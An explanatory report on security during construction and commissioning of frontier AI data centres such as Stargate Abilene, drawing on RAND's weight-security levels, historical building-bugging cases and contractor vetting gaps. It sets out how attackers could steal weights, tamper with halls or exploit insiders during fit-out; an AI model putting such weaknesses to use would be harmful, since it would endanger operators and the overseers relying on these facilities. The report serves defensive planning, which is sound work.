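# Security during the construction and commissioning of frontier AI data centres

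## How is an AI data centre built, and what needs protecting along the way?

A data centre is a building full of computers, together with the power and cooling plant that keeps them running. A frontier AI data centre is one where a company trains or runs the most capable AI models. These sites have become very large. Stargate, a $500 billion programme by the AI developer OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank, had seven US sites under way in April 2026, with a combined planned capacity of more than 9 gigawatts. That is comparable to New York City's peak power demand, according to *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and public filings.

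Once a facility is running, its operator protects it with guards, locks, access logs and network monitoring. During construction, those protections are still being put in place, while thousands of people from dozens of firms need to enter the site, many of them to work in the rooms that will later hold the computers. Construction security means protecting the site, the equipment and the information about both until handover, when control and responsibility pass from the builder to the operator.

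### From bare land to running computers

The construction of the first Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, is well documented publicly. A project like this starts with a search for land and power. At Abilene, the developer Lancium handled both, and its role ended there, according to Robb (2025) in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. The construction firm Mortenson has worked on the campus's substations and grid connections since 2022, according to its own *Abilene Data Center Development*. So contractors were working on the project roughly two years before anyone cleared ground for a data hall.

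Design went quickly. In March 2024 about 25 people, including architects, engineers and contractors, flew to the San Francisco office of Crusoe, the company behind the buildings, and sketched the layout and schedule on whiteboards (ENR, *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job*). The president of Rosendin, the electrical contractor, later said the team produced drawings that Crusoe could "go sell and lease out within months" (ACP, *Crusoe Energy's West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale and Collaboration*). A tenant who signs after the drawings are done takes on a building whose walls, entrances and cable routes others have already chosen.

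Crews then clear the land, pour foundations, raise a steel frame and enclose it with panels to form the shell. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the land clearing for the first two buildings to 31 May 2024. Crews enclosed each building, a single storey of 474,000 square feet, in under eight weeks.

The next phase is fit-out, the installation of power, cooling, cabling, racks and computers inside the finished shell. Developers in Texas sometimes register the shell and the fit-out as separate projects. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's register entry *Abilene Building 10* (2025) covers a "core and shell" due to be built from March 2026 to May 2027. The department's *Abilene Campus Core Building* (2025) covers offices and a data hall inside an existing shell. In the first Abilene buildings, each data hall took about ten months from start to energising, and crews worked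 in several halls at once. Under a method the contractors called hopscotch, the crew that finished hall A went on to hall C. This saves time, but it also means that one crew can pass through much of a campus.

The computers arrive in racks, late in the fit-out. Each Abilene hall has room for about 500 racks, and Oracle began delivering the first ones, which use Nvidia's GB200 chips, in June 2025.

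Commissioning is staged testing to show that equipment and whole systems work before anyone relies on them. The industry usually divides it into five levels, from factory checks on single machines to a test of the entire building. In Gravel2Gavel's *A Customized Approach to Data Center Construction*, lawyers at the firm Pillsbury explain that practical problems often occur where the power, cooling, controls and network connect. The tests therefore have to simulate failures and peak loads across all of them together.

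Handover and the start of operation are hard to date because companies use similar words for different events. The developer Vantage gave late 2026 as the delivery date for a building in Shackelford County, Texas. Epoch AI notes that this is when the tenant receives the building, and the tenant still has work to do after that. But when Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had "delivered" six of Abilene's eight buildings to the customer, Epoch AI took this to mean that the chips were installed and ready for use.

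The order above applies to a single hall. On a campus the stages overlap, and at Abilene they overlapped a lot. On 22 July 2025, OpenAI announced that it had recently begun early training and inference (running a trained model) there (*Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle*, 2025). Epoch AI's timeline has the interior work on Building 1 due only in September. Crusoe (2025) announced on 30 September that the first phase was running, but a satellite image from a few days earlier shows trucks and construction equipment still beside Building 2, and Building 3 had only some of its chillers. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings came into use around the start of November 2026. These dates are partly inferred from photographs and permits, and could be off by weeks. Even so, AI work and heavy construction shared the campus for more than a year.

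### Who controls what

On an ordinary large project, a landowner or developer hires a general contractor, who hires subcontractors and controls who enters the site. Equipment makers ship to the site. A commissioning agent, usually a separate firm that the owner pays, plans and witnesses the tests. An operator then takes over and runs the building.

The Abilene site involves more parties than that. Lancium handled land and power. The buildings belong to a $15 billion joint venture of Crusoe, funds of the asset manager Blue Owl, and the investment company Primary Digital Infrastructure (RCR Wireless, *Crusoe secures $11.6bn for OpenAI's Stargate DC in Texas*). Three prime contractors, DPR Construction, Rosendin and Southland, each report directly to Crusoe, and there is no single general contractor. DPR runs the schedule, safety and logistics for everyone. When ENR reported on the site in mid-2025,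 DPR was managing 60 subcontractors and the other two primes had another 30. The site had 2,785 crew members in late July, with a peak of nearly 5,000 still to come.

Responsibility for equipment is also split. A Rosendin subsidiary made 60 percent of the electrical infrastructure off site, while Crusoe bought other equipment itself and had it waiting for the electricians. The Pillsbury lawyers say such "owner-furnished" equipment is far more common in data centres than elsewhere. They advise that the contract settle who receives, stores and installs it, since otherwise equipment can sit on site with no one firm clearly responsible for it.

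The computers and the building have different owners. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, and an OpenAI spokesperson said Oracle was in charge of sourcing and operating the supercomputer (Data Center Dynamics, *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene*). OpenAI worked with Oracle on the design and uses the supercomputer. OpenAI, whose models will run in the building, is thus Oracle's customer, and Oracle depends on the company that built the halls.

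Vantage, STACK Infrastructure, Related Digital and SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy are each developing one or more of the remaining Stargate campuses. The contractor Walbridge broke ground on one of them in June 2026, with a planned workforce of about 700 union tradespeople (Obando, 2026, *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*). In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, which has more capacity than the seven earlier sites combined (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

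A tenant can influence the building site mainly through contracts. The Pillsbury lawyers write that traditional construction contracts rarely address cybersecurity, and that their physical security provisions tend to stop at fencing and perhaps access badges. They recommend that owners write security duties into the main contract and pass them down to every vendor and subcontractor. This is one law firm's drafting advice, not based on a survey, and it does not show what Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI agreed. It does suggest that a tenant who wants stronger security has to ask for it early.

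### What is at stake before a model arrives

The most valuable thing an AI data centre will hold is a set of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model. The site holds no weights during construction, but there can still be other things worth stealing.

One thing that needs protecting is design information. Drawings and specifications show where power enters, how the cooling works, where cables run and where the security equipment will go. Many people need parts of this information to do their jobs. When the Abilene team had to replace some equipment, 84 office staff from several firms worked on the changes. Some of the information is also public. Epoch AI's sources for Abilene include a permit application with blueprints of the first two buildings. An owner cannot keep the outline of such a campus secret and probably should not try, which makes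 it more important to decide early which details need protection.

The integrity of the building and its equipment matters for longer. Tampering is an unauthorised change to a building, device or piece of software. An undetected change made during fit-out may still be there when the weights arrive. This is the main reason that protecting weights requires attention to construction.

The opening date also needs protecting, because an attacker could slow a rival down without stealing anything. Bentley, a construction-software company, says that DPR oversees about $10 million of installed work on a typical day at Abilene, and that a one-day delay could cost millions. Bentley sells tools for keeping such projects on schedule, so it has a reason to stress the cost of delays.

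Attackers may have any of three aims. Theft takes a copy of something valuable, such as model weights. Sabotage damages, delays or quietly degrades a facility or the models trained in it. Spying on plans collects information, often long before anyone uses it. One can lead to another. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that leaked research secrets can help attackers sabotage the company they came from. Thiergart also argued that sabotage becomes more tempting when rival countries are close to each other in AI, because a setback at the wrong moment could decide who leads. That argument depends on how long a damaged project would take to recover, which Thiergart said nobody knows.

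An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, or whose access someone else exploits. People tend to forget the second case. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview, a restricted model from the AI company Anthropic, through a third-party contractor's access. The contractor need not have meant any harm. Practically everyone who enters a construction site could therefore become an insider, including the delivery driver and the electrician on a three-week job, although the great majority will never do anything wrong.

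### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of AI security mostly use a scale that RAND (2024), a US research organisation, introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*. It has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each corresponding to a stronger attacker than the last. RAND's benchmark for each level is a list of measures that builds on those of the levels below. The right-hand column gives only the measures for physical access to the weights.

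| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Physical security in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | What a commercial cloud provider already has |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort | Guards, entry for authorised people only, a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Guards or locks at all times, sweeps for intruders and unauthorised devices |
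| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations | More guards, a log of all access, no devices near the systems that store weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous routine inspection of devices |

RAND's scale covers insiders only from SL3, although RAND says they are among the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A builder who aimed for SL2 would therefore miss most of what can go wrong on a site with thousands of workers.

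The scale is popular, but it covers only the theft or copying of weights, not attacks that alter a model or disable it. RAND considered five settings in which models need protection (training, research, internal use, public access and use on another organisation's premises). In all five the model already exists, and none is a construction site. Parts of RAND's work are still relevant to construction. At SL3 it calls for securing the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners, and it concluded that SL5 would mean rethinking how companies build data centres.

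RAND's evidence is also weakest on construction. It comes largely from interviews with about thirty experts, who mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and agreed that insiders are a serious danger. Their answers varied widely on physical break-ins, supply-chain attacks and spies recruiting staff.

Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from spring 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, with a few SL4-type measures. The two estimates are consistent if we allow for a year's progress, though both are informed guesses, not audits. Nobody puts the industry at SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could make full use of frontier AI and also defend it against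 the most capable states. Nevo led the RAND study, so this judgement comes from the same school of thought as that study.

All these estimates rate AI companies. A laboratory at SL3 can still rent a hall whose builders worked to no level at all.

### Which protections exist, and when?

Which protections work depends on the stage of the project, and people assume some are in place before they are. Electronic locks need doors, power and a network, while monitoring needs equipment to monitor and somebody to watch the alerts. Until the permanent systems are in, a site runs on temporary ones. The Pillsbury lawyers list these among the weaknesses typical before turnover, along with open network ports, default passwords and uncontrolled access.

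Even the guard post may not be ready when construction starts. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's entry for Abilene's seventh building, *Project Plaid* (2025), includes a new guard house of about 300 square feet in the same job as the data hall, with work due to run from June 2025 to December 2026. The site may still have been guarded throughout, since contractors can staff a temporary gate and the guard house may have been ready long before the hall. But the order of construction matters more as the target security level rises. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, lists facility construction among the measures that owners must plan years ahead because they "cannot be retrofitted on short notice".

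In late July 2025, OpenAI was already running early training jobs at Abilene while 2,785 construction workers were on the site. This raises the question of which permanent locks, logs and monitoring systems were working by then, and who had checked them. A photograph in OpenAI's announcement that month shows server racks and security cameras, but not whether the cameras were switched on.

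## Have buildings been compromised while they were being built?

A spy service that wants access to a secure building can start while contractors are still putting up the walls, years before the finished building's guards, locks and alarms are working. The Soviet Union did this to the US embassy building in Moscow, and the United States took almost 15 years to repair the damage. It is less clear that anyone would go to the same trouble over an AI data centre.

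### Why start early, and why not?

More people usually have access to a building during construction than at any other time. An attacker might need help from only one of the thousands of people on a site like Abilene, and that person need not know what the help is for. Records from this period tend to be sparse, because electronic entry logs may not be running yet and crews change often. By the time somebody asks who worked in a particular room, the subcontractor may have gone out of business.

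An early change can also last, because nobody has a routine reason to open a wall once crews have closed it. In *Embassy Moscow*, Hyde (1990), the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, reminded the House of Representatives that the United States held its Moscow site on an 85-year lease. He added that the age of a listening device does not matter as long as it works. American staff had recently removed microphones from the consulate in Leningrad, where they had apparently been working for decades.

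However, an attacker who tampers with a building early in construction may not know who will use it. Plans also change, and a modification made to suit one layout may be useless in the next. If the owner finds the modification, the attacker loses access, alerts the target and may expose whoever helped.

Attackers may also have easier ways to steal from an AI company than bribing an electrician on a construction site, such as hacking the company from abroad or recruiting someone who works there. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. A former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone about two weaknesses that could have let attackers steal model weights. Staff had reported one of them on the company's internal chat, but it was left unaddressed for months. OpenAI replied that the claims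 appeared outdated.

How much these objections matter depends on what the attacker wants. Hacking or recruitment is probably an easier way to get a single copy of a model's weights than compromising the building. Compromising the building is more attractive to someone who wants access for years, or the ability to shut a site down at a chosen moment. Tenants also do not stay unknown for long. OpenAI's use of Abilene was public while most of the campus was still under construction.

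### Who built the US embassy in Moscow?

In 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange sites for new embassies, and in December 1972, after more than three years of negotiation, they signed terms for building them. The host country would build the foundations and structure with its own materials, according to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*. The owner would supervise the remaining work and choose the materials for it, but would use local workers. The owner would have complete control only over the interior of the top four floors.

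A Soviet contractor built the frame of the chancery, the main office building of the American embassy in Moscow. *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'* (Hyde, 1990) gives the State Department's three reasons for accepting this. If Americans worked in Moscow, the Soviets could bring their own workers to Washington. Soviet labour might also be cheaper, and the Soviets had built all the other foreign embassies in Moscow.

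Work on the new US embassy in Moscow began in 1979. Soviet firms made the precast concrete parts off site, with no Americans present. The most detailed public account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987). It compares the Moscow site with the one in Washington, where American workers were building the new Soviet embassy.

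| | Soviet practice in Washington | US practice in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Changed without warning during bidding; rooms labelled only "office area" | Gave the name of almost every office |
| Concrete | Only concrete poured on site | Precast parts, made off site without US supervision |
| Materials | Full inspection before use, with frequent stoppages | Looser inspection; the schedule came first |
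| Supervision | About 30 people for 100 workers | 20 to 30 people for 600 to 800 workers |
| Daily control | Badges and a fixed work schedule, both enforced | No effective system |
| Perimeter | Tight security, cameras inside and out | Sensors and cameras, soon out of action after "mishaps" |

In Washington, there was one Soviet supervisor for every three or four workers, while in Moscow each American had to watch between 20 and 40. Hyde reports even fewer supervisors, saying that the contract allowed the State Department nine on site and that sometimes only five were there. The committee was counting Navy construction troops who watched the workers, so its figure and Hyde's may cover different jobs.

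Vetting on the American side was also poor. In April 1987 a State Department official named Lamb admitted to Congress that the American supervisors had lacked security clearances until late 1986, more than a year after work on the building was halted, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. Almost half the employees of the US company responsible for the electrical and mechanical systems lacked the clearances they needed, according to a 1986 Senate report cited in the Heritage Foundation's *The Crisis of Security at State*. The American design team had also employed a Soviet engineer who returned to the Soviet Union soon after finishing the work. Investigators never established whether the engineer was working for the KGB.

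The Soviet precautions in Washington support one argument against early attacks, because they show that vague, changing plans can protect a building, at least when the owner keeps them vague on purpose. An AI developer who changes a layout to fit new chips gets some of the same protection by accident, but the contractors still receive the new drawings.

### When did the Americans find out?

American officials expected the Soviets to bug the building. They planned to find the devices and neutralise them, relying on inspection to catch any tampering.

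The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence dates the first clear warnings to 1979. In 1980, about six months after crews had started on the foundation, the KGB defector Victor Sheymov told the Americans to stop work. Hyde says the first independent confirmation came in 1982. That year a team from the National Security Agency, which handles US electronic intelligence, found the building "honeycombed with insecurities", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012).

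Construction went on for three more years, until the acting American project director told the Soviet contractor to stop on 17 August 1985. The building was then about 65 percent complete. Hyde writes that people disagreed about who was to blame for the delay in stopping work. Some accused the State Department of ignoring the warnings to avoid a diplomatic row and a longer wait for new offices, and others blamed the intelligence agencies for believing that they could find and remove every device. Hyde thought both were probably to blame.

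Thorough inspection began only after construction was halted. The teams found devices throughout the structure, in what the Senate committee called the largest bugging operation in history, but they could not show that they had found everything. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary who spent five months studying the building for the State Department, testified in June 1987 that the United States did not yet understand the technology or the strategy behind it. Engineers had also begun to worry that the searches were damaging the structure.

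Inspection found the tampering but did not make the building usable. The committee's witnesses had no confidence that any measure could make the chancery safe for sensitive conversations. The Americans had prepared to find devices one at a time and had no plan for a building they could no longer trust at all.

### What did the remedy cost?

In April 1987 the Senate committee recommended demolishing the chancery. The government had spent about $23 million of the $65 million budgeted for it. Schlesinger thought that replacing the top three of its eight floors would be enough, perhaps with an annex for the most sensitive work. The Reagan administration backed demolition in October 1988. The Bush administration restudied the question, and the White House chose demolition again in December 1989.

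The State Department estimated that removing everything above the basement and rebuilding would cost $270 million. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the estimate in *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990) and attributed most of the total to security requirements. The State Department rejected three alternatives, estimated at $222 million to $336 million, as too slow, too expensive or not secure enough. GAO warned that all these figures might be too low because nobody had finished a design. Delays and higher inflation forecasts had already added about $13 million to the preferred option.

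Congress disagreed about whether to demolish the new embassy. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 16 to 0 against demolition in 1990, while Senate appropriators tried to fund its start. House appropriators opposed demolition because of the price. Diplomats stayed in the old embassy, where the government had spent $35 million on renovations after confirming the problems at the new site.

In December 1991 Vadim Bakatin, then head of the KGB, gave the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, the plans of the bugging operation and a case of devices. He hoped that the Americans could now finish the building. Strauss answered that people would suspect the KGB of keeping back a quarter of the devices. The Moscow case is proved, because American inspectors had already found the devices and the KGB had now admitted the operation. It also shows how hard it is to restore trust in a building, since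 even the attacker's own plans were not enough.

The new Russian government agreed in June 1992 that Americans could finish the building with American materials and to an American design. According to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow, Congress appropriated $240 million in the 1992 and 1993 budgets but did not approve the plan until October 1994. Contractors with top secret clearances began taking the building down to the sixth-floor slab in January 1997, then added four new floors and a penthouse. Staff could move in from 5 May 2000. The Americans had given up on clearing the whole building of bugs, so they kept secret work to the floors they had built themselves and used the lower, Soviet-built floors for public functions and other less sensitive work.

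Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the final cost at more than $370 million. The original estimate for the whole complex, including housing, was $75 million to $100 million, according to GAO's *Overseas Construction* (1987). The bugging explains only part of the difference. GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1987) also lists inflation, new requirements, poor site preparation and a Soviet contractor short of skilled workers, although security revisions were the most expensive changes. Nearly 15 years passed between the halt and the opening. Demolition and rebuilding took a little over three of those years, and most of the rest went on studies, negotiations and disagreements about what to do.

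### Did the Soviets have cheaper options?

While the new US embassy in Moscow was being built, the Soviets were also spying on the old one. In 1984 the Americans discovered bugs in the old embassy's typewriters. In December 1986 a Marine guard, Clayton Lonetree, admitted helping the KGB obtain classified material. The embassy had also employed more than 200 Soviet citizens in support jobs. While the investigation continued, the Senate committee assumed the worst case, which was that the KGB had repeatedly spent hours inside the most sensitive rooms.

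Those methods probably produced more intelligence than the new chancery did, since no diplomats had moved into the bugged building. By that measure, doubts about the value of early attacks are reasonable. But the KGB used both approaches, and a state with a large budget could do the same. Bugging the chancery also kept the United States out of its own building for years. For a company racing to train a model, losing a facility for that long could be worse than losing some information.

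The comparison with AI data centres has limits. The Soviet Union controlled the workers, materials and factories, and it knew who the tenant would be a decade before construction started. A US developer is not bound by treaty to hire a rival state's contractor. The devices were also meant to pick up conversations, and few of a data centre's most valuable secrets are spoken aloud in its halls. The more useful lesson for AI is that acting late is expensive. The structure was already in place by the time the Americans took the problem seriously, and no cheap options remained.

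### Brussels, Canberra and Addis Ababa

The closest thing to a second confirmed case is the bugging of the Justus Lipsius building in Brussels, the headquarters of the Council of the European Union. On 28 February 2003, a technician repairing a fault in an interpreters' booth found equipment that did not belong to the system. Within two weeks, security staff had found four listening devices, aimed at the British, French, German, Spanish and Austrian delegations.

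Belgium's intelligence oversight committee, the Comité permanent R, investigated how the country's intelligence services had handled the case. Its 2010 report, *Rapport de l’enquête sur la manière dont les services de renseignement belges*, says that experts from four of the affected countries thought the equipment dated from the building's construction. The Belgian security service estimated that it was installed in 1994 or 1995. If that is right, the devices went unnoticed for at least seven years and were found only after something broke.

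Belgium had handed the building over to the EU fully fitted out. In March 2003 the head of Belgium's security service warned ministers that this could become a serious problem if the devices had been there from the start. The Council's own security office then had to investigate telephone subcontractors years after they had done the work, which it found an enormous task. Belgian investigators checked four technicians and found nothing significant against them. In March 2010 the result of the judicial inquiry was still unknown. Officials have confirmed that the devices existed, but the devices' age is an official assessment and the culprit is unknown. In Moscow it was clear who the builders were, so Brussels is the better example of how much harder an investigation becomes once the contractors have left.

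The evidence is weaker in the Canberra case, which concerns stolen plans. In May 2013 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) alleged that hackers had gone through a building contractor to steal the blueprints of the new headquarters of ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency. The ABC said the plans covered communications cabling, server locations and security systems. According to the German broadcaster DW, the ABC also said the attack had been traced to a server in China.

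Julia Gillard, the prime minister, called the report inaccurate and would not go into detail. George Brandis, a senior opposition politician, said after a confidential briefing that "these events did take place some time ago", according to the South China Morning Post's *Australian lawmaker confirms China hacked spy base*. His remark may not have confirmed the report. Unnamed security officials said in the Newcastle Herald's *Opposition told ASIO hack not successful* that hackers had tried to get into contractors' systems in 2009 and 2010, with malware that targeted building drawings, but had obtained no sensitive classified information. According to them, Brandis had heard the same thing in the briefing. The ABC stood by its story.

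The government declined to comment on the alleged theft in a written answer to parliament (Senate Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs, *Question No. SBE14/200*), but stated that nothing in the programme had affected the construction schedule. The delays came first from the collapse of a major subcontractor, and later from problems during the commissioning of critical building services and security systems.

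The claim of a theft therefore rests on a press report, which anonymous officials deny. The attempts to hack contractors are somewhat better supported, because the same officials acknowledged them. If they happened, they complicate the argument that remote hacking makes an early attack unnecessary, because hacking a contractor can be part of an early attack. Plans for cables and alarms are also most useful to an attacker who intends to return.

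The third case is the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China built and paid for. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde cited anonymous officials as saying that the building's computers had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. The organisation had discovered the transfers a year earlier and replaced its servers, and a search then found hidden microphones, according to Africanews' *AU has no secret files, nothing for China to spy on* (2018).

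China's government rejected the story, as the title of DW's *China calls AU spying report 'preposterous'* (2018) indicates. Moussa Faki Mahamat, head of the African Union Commission, said the allegations were false. The Express Tribune reported that he had seen "no evidence of espionage in the building". Both had diplomatic reasons to play the story down, and Faki made one of his denials alongside China's foreign minister. But Le Monde's sources were anonymous, so the case rests on press reports that officials have denied. The accounts also leave open whether the alleged microphones and transfers were put in place during construction or after the building opened.

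A later incident in the same building shows that outsiders can compromise a building's security without interfering with its construction. In January 2020 the African Union discovered that hackers were redirecting footage from its security cameras, according to CCDCOE's *African Union headquarters hack (2020)*, an entry in a database of cyber incidents. The suspected group is allegedly based in China. It is unclear whether the incident is linked to the events that Le Monde reported.

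### What is known about AI data centres?

Gladstone AI's study contains the most specific public claims about attacks on AI facilities. National security officials and data centre operators told its researchers about two incidents. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from an AI data centre belonging to a leading US technology company. In the other, an attack on a component at a similar site failed, but could have shut down the whole facility for months if it had succeeded. Perrigo gives no names or dates for either incident, and nothing in the account connects them to construction. Both claims are second-hand and come from a firm that advises on AI security, so neither incident counts as a confirmed case of compromise during construction.

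If no operator has ever confirmed such a case, that would be only weak evidence that none has occurred. For example, if you think there is a 10 percent chance that someone has tampered with a particular site, and a 10 percent chance that the public would know by now if they had, hearing nothing should lower your estimate only to about 9 percent. These numbers are invented, but the estimate will barely change as long as most tampering would stay hidden or unreported.

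There are good reasons to think that much tampering would go undetected or unreported. The Brussels devices apparently lasted for years in a building used by diplomats, and were found because of a repair. Abilene's first halls have been running for less than two years. Owners may not be looking for tampering, and a company that found some would have to weigh disclosure against the effects on its tenants, its investors and any investigation. Governments often refuse to comment, as Australia did.

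The lack of reported tampering at AI data centres is not evidence of a cover-up either, because there would also be no reports if no tampering had occurred. The known cases involve an embassy and the headquarters of an intelligence service and two international organisations, all obvious targets for foreign spies, so they cannot be used to estimate how often attackers target commercial construction sites. Better evidence would have to come from owners who open up and inspect finished halls and publish the results even when they find nothing.

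## Who works on these sites, and how well are they vetted?

An AI campus takes far more people to build than to run. Meta expects its site in El Paso, Texas, to have more than 4,000 workers at the peak of construction and more than 300 employees afterwards (Skinner, 2026, *How many jobs do data centers create?*). If Meta vetted only its operating staff, it would check about one person for every 13 on site at the peak. The builders work for contractors, and the site's owner may not know who they all are.

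### How many people build an AI campus?

Abilene's workforce grew quickly. In January 2025, Crusoe told Advisor Perspectives (2025) that just over 1,000 construction workers were on site, and by late July there were 2,785. In June 2026, Souders (2026), a senior vice president at Oracle, reported "up to 9,000 workers onsite to date" in *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*, a response to Chow's (2026) TIME investigation, *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*. Chow also cites Oracle, but gives a figure of about 8,000 people who had worked 20 million hours.

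It is unclear whether these figures mean the most people on site at one time or everyone who has ever worked there. Working 20 million hours in the two years since crews began clearing land would take about 3,800 people at 50 hours a week. If only 8,000 people had ever worked there, they would have stayed for nearly a year on average, which seems long for a site where many crews come to do one job. More than 8,000 people have therefore probably had access.

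The table gives the largest published figure for each of five campuses. Most of these figures are forecasts from the companies or from state agencies, both of which have reasons to advertise jobs.

| Campus | Construction workers | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Up to 9,000 | Oracle's figure to June 2026 (Souders) |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 7,500 | Forecast peak |
| Microsoft Pecos, Texas | Over 6,000 | Forecast peak (Skinner) |
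| Meta El Paso, Texas | Over 4,000 | Forecast peak (Skinner) |
| Walbridge's Stargate campus | About 700 | Planned union workforce (Obando) |

The first four all match or exceed what used to count as a very large job. The consultancy magazine ThinkSet puts the typical peak workforce at 1,500 to 3,000 for a large data centre, and up to 4,000 for the biggest.

Workforce forecasts can also go out of date while a site is being planned. In December 2025, Meta's *One Year In* reported 3,700 construction workers at Hyperion and predicted a peak of 5,000 by June 2026. Meta then expanded the campus, and Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* put the expected peak at 7,500. A security team that had hired enough guards for the first forecast would have needed 50% more.

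### Why might the owner not know who is on site?

The owner of a large site usually has contracts only with the main contractors. They hire subcontractors, which may pass part of the work to smaller companies or bring in agency workers. Each firm hires its own people and keeps its own records, so the owner knows less about the workers at each lower tier.

At Abilene, the three prime contractors had about 90 subcontractors between them in mid-2025. One of the three, Rosendin, had about 1,800 craft workers there at its peak, according to Construction Digest. Hyperion's three main contractors are Turner, DPR and Mortenson (Construction Digital's *How Meta’s Hyperion Expansion is Boosting US Construction*). Meta says more than 160 Louisiana businesses support the construction, along with dozens of food vendors who bring meals to the site every day. Local firms can look for subcontracts through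 a free state website, so new companies keep joining the project.

Some people who enter these sites, such as delivery drivers, work among the construction crews but are not on any crew list. Chow describes a truck driver who was injured while delivering a concrete box of electrical components to Abilene's second Stargate site, and who went back several times with other loads. Another driver was delivering concrete.

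Companies' answers to questions about workers' immigration status show how responsibility moves down the tiers of contractors. An anonymous electrician at Abilene alleged to Chow that undocumented workers were on the site, and nothing public confirms the claim. Crusoe replied that it hires only people authorised to work in the United States, which appears to cover its own hiring but not that of every subcontractor. Souders wrote that construction employers on the site must verify eligibility, but did not say whether Oracle checks that they do. In a separate case, immigration agents detained 27 workers at a university repair project in Texas, and the contractor told ENR that the matter "involved a subcontractor".

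A badge system helps, but someone has to update it as firms come and go. The site's layout changes too. In *Where Construction Meets Security*, David Fortune describes data centre sites with more than 1,000 contractors, temporary entrances and access points that keep moving. His company sells temporary security equipment, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but his description fits what contractors say about Abilene.

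Outsiders sometimes find out who is entering a site before its operator does. In January 2026, sheriff's deputies in Richland Parish stopped commercial trucks for traffic violations on their way into the Hyperion site. They found 13 people who were in the country unlawfully and handed them to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to Lincoln Parish Journal's *ICE detains 13 near Richland Parish data center site* (2026). None had a valid Louisiana driving licence, though truck drivers often hold licences from other states. There was no suggestion of spying, but a traffic stop established the identities of people on their way into one of the largest AI sites in the world.

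### Shortages and turnover

Owners who want stricter vetting are competing for workers who can easily find jobs elsewhere. In the *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* from the Associated General Contractors of America, a trade association, 81 percent of construction firms with openings for electricians had trouble filling them. Electricians are especially important to data centre projects because electrical work makes up about half of the "pad-ready" scope, according to the magazine *Construction Executive*. It also reports that projects are bringing in travelling crews and training many newcomers to the industry.

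There is less evidence on commissioning engineers, whom AGC did not count separately. Its survey found that 64 percent of firms with openings for engineers of any kind struggled to fill them, as did 66 percent of those looking for quality-control staff. MarketScale's *The Next Data Center Bottleneck Isn’t Power or Cooling — It’s People* summarises a podcast whose speakers argue that AI is growing faster than the supply of trained people and faster than good commissioning practice. This is industry opinion, but it is consistent with AGC's figures. A shortage of commissioning staff would be worse for security than a shortage of concrete workers, because commissioning staff get access to the controls of the whole building.

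Many new workers also leave quickly. In AGC's survey, 83 percent of firms had lost at least some new field employees within 90 days, and 42 percent said that new hires failed to turn up or quit soon after starting. Because these percentages count firms rather than workers, they do not give a turnover rate. But even at a modest rate, such as 5 percent a month, a site that kept 4,000 workers for a year would admit another 2,400 people who needed checking.

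Companies are trying to keep workers for longer. DPR offers people who move to remote projects a living allowance, a travel stipend and bonuses, according to HR Dive (2026). Meta is spending $115 million on free training with guaranteed jobs on data centre projects (Loria, *Meta earmarks $115M for workforce academy to support data center construction*, 2026). Both could help security, although neither is a security programme. If one worker stays for a year instead of being replaced several times, fewer people need initial checks, and supervisors are more likely to notice a stranger on a crew they know.

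Vetting can make the shortage worse. AGC found that 36 percent of firms had trouble hiring because candidates lacked a credential such as a driving licence, a work permit or a clean background check. The survey grouped these into one answer option, so it does not show how many candidates failed a background check.

### What does each check reveal?

A company that says it has "vetted" its workers could mean several things. The UK government's basic standard for its own staff covers identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record (Government Digital and Data's *The vetting process*). Jobs with access to more sensitive information may need further vetting. The table separates these checks, which people often confuse.

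| Check | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and right to work | False documents; a person who may not legally work | Intentions, loyalties or past conduct |
| Criminal record | Recorded offences in the places searched | Undetected crimes, many foreign records, pressure from others |
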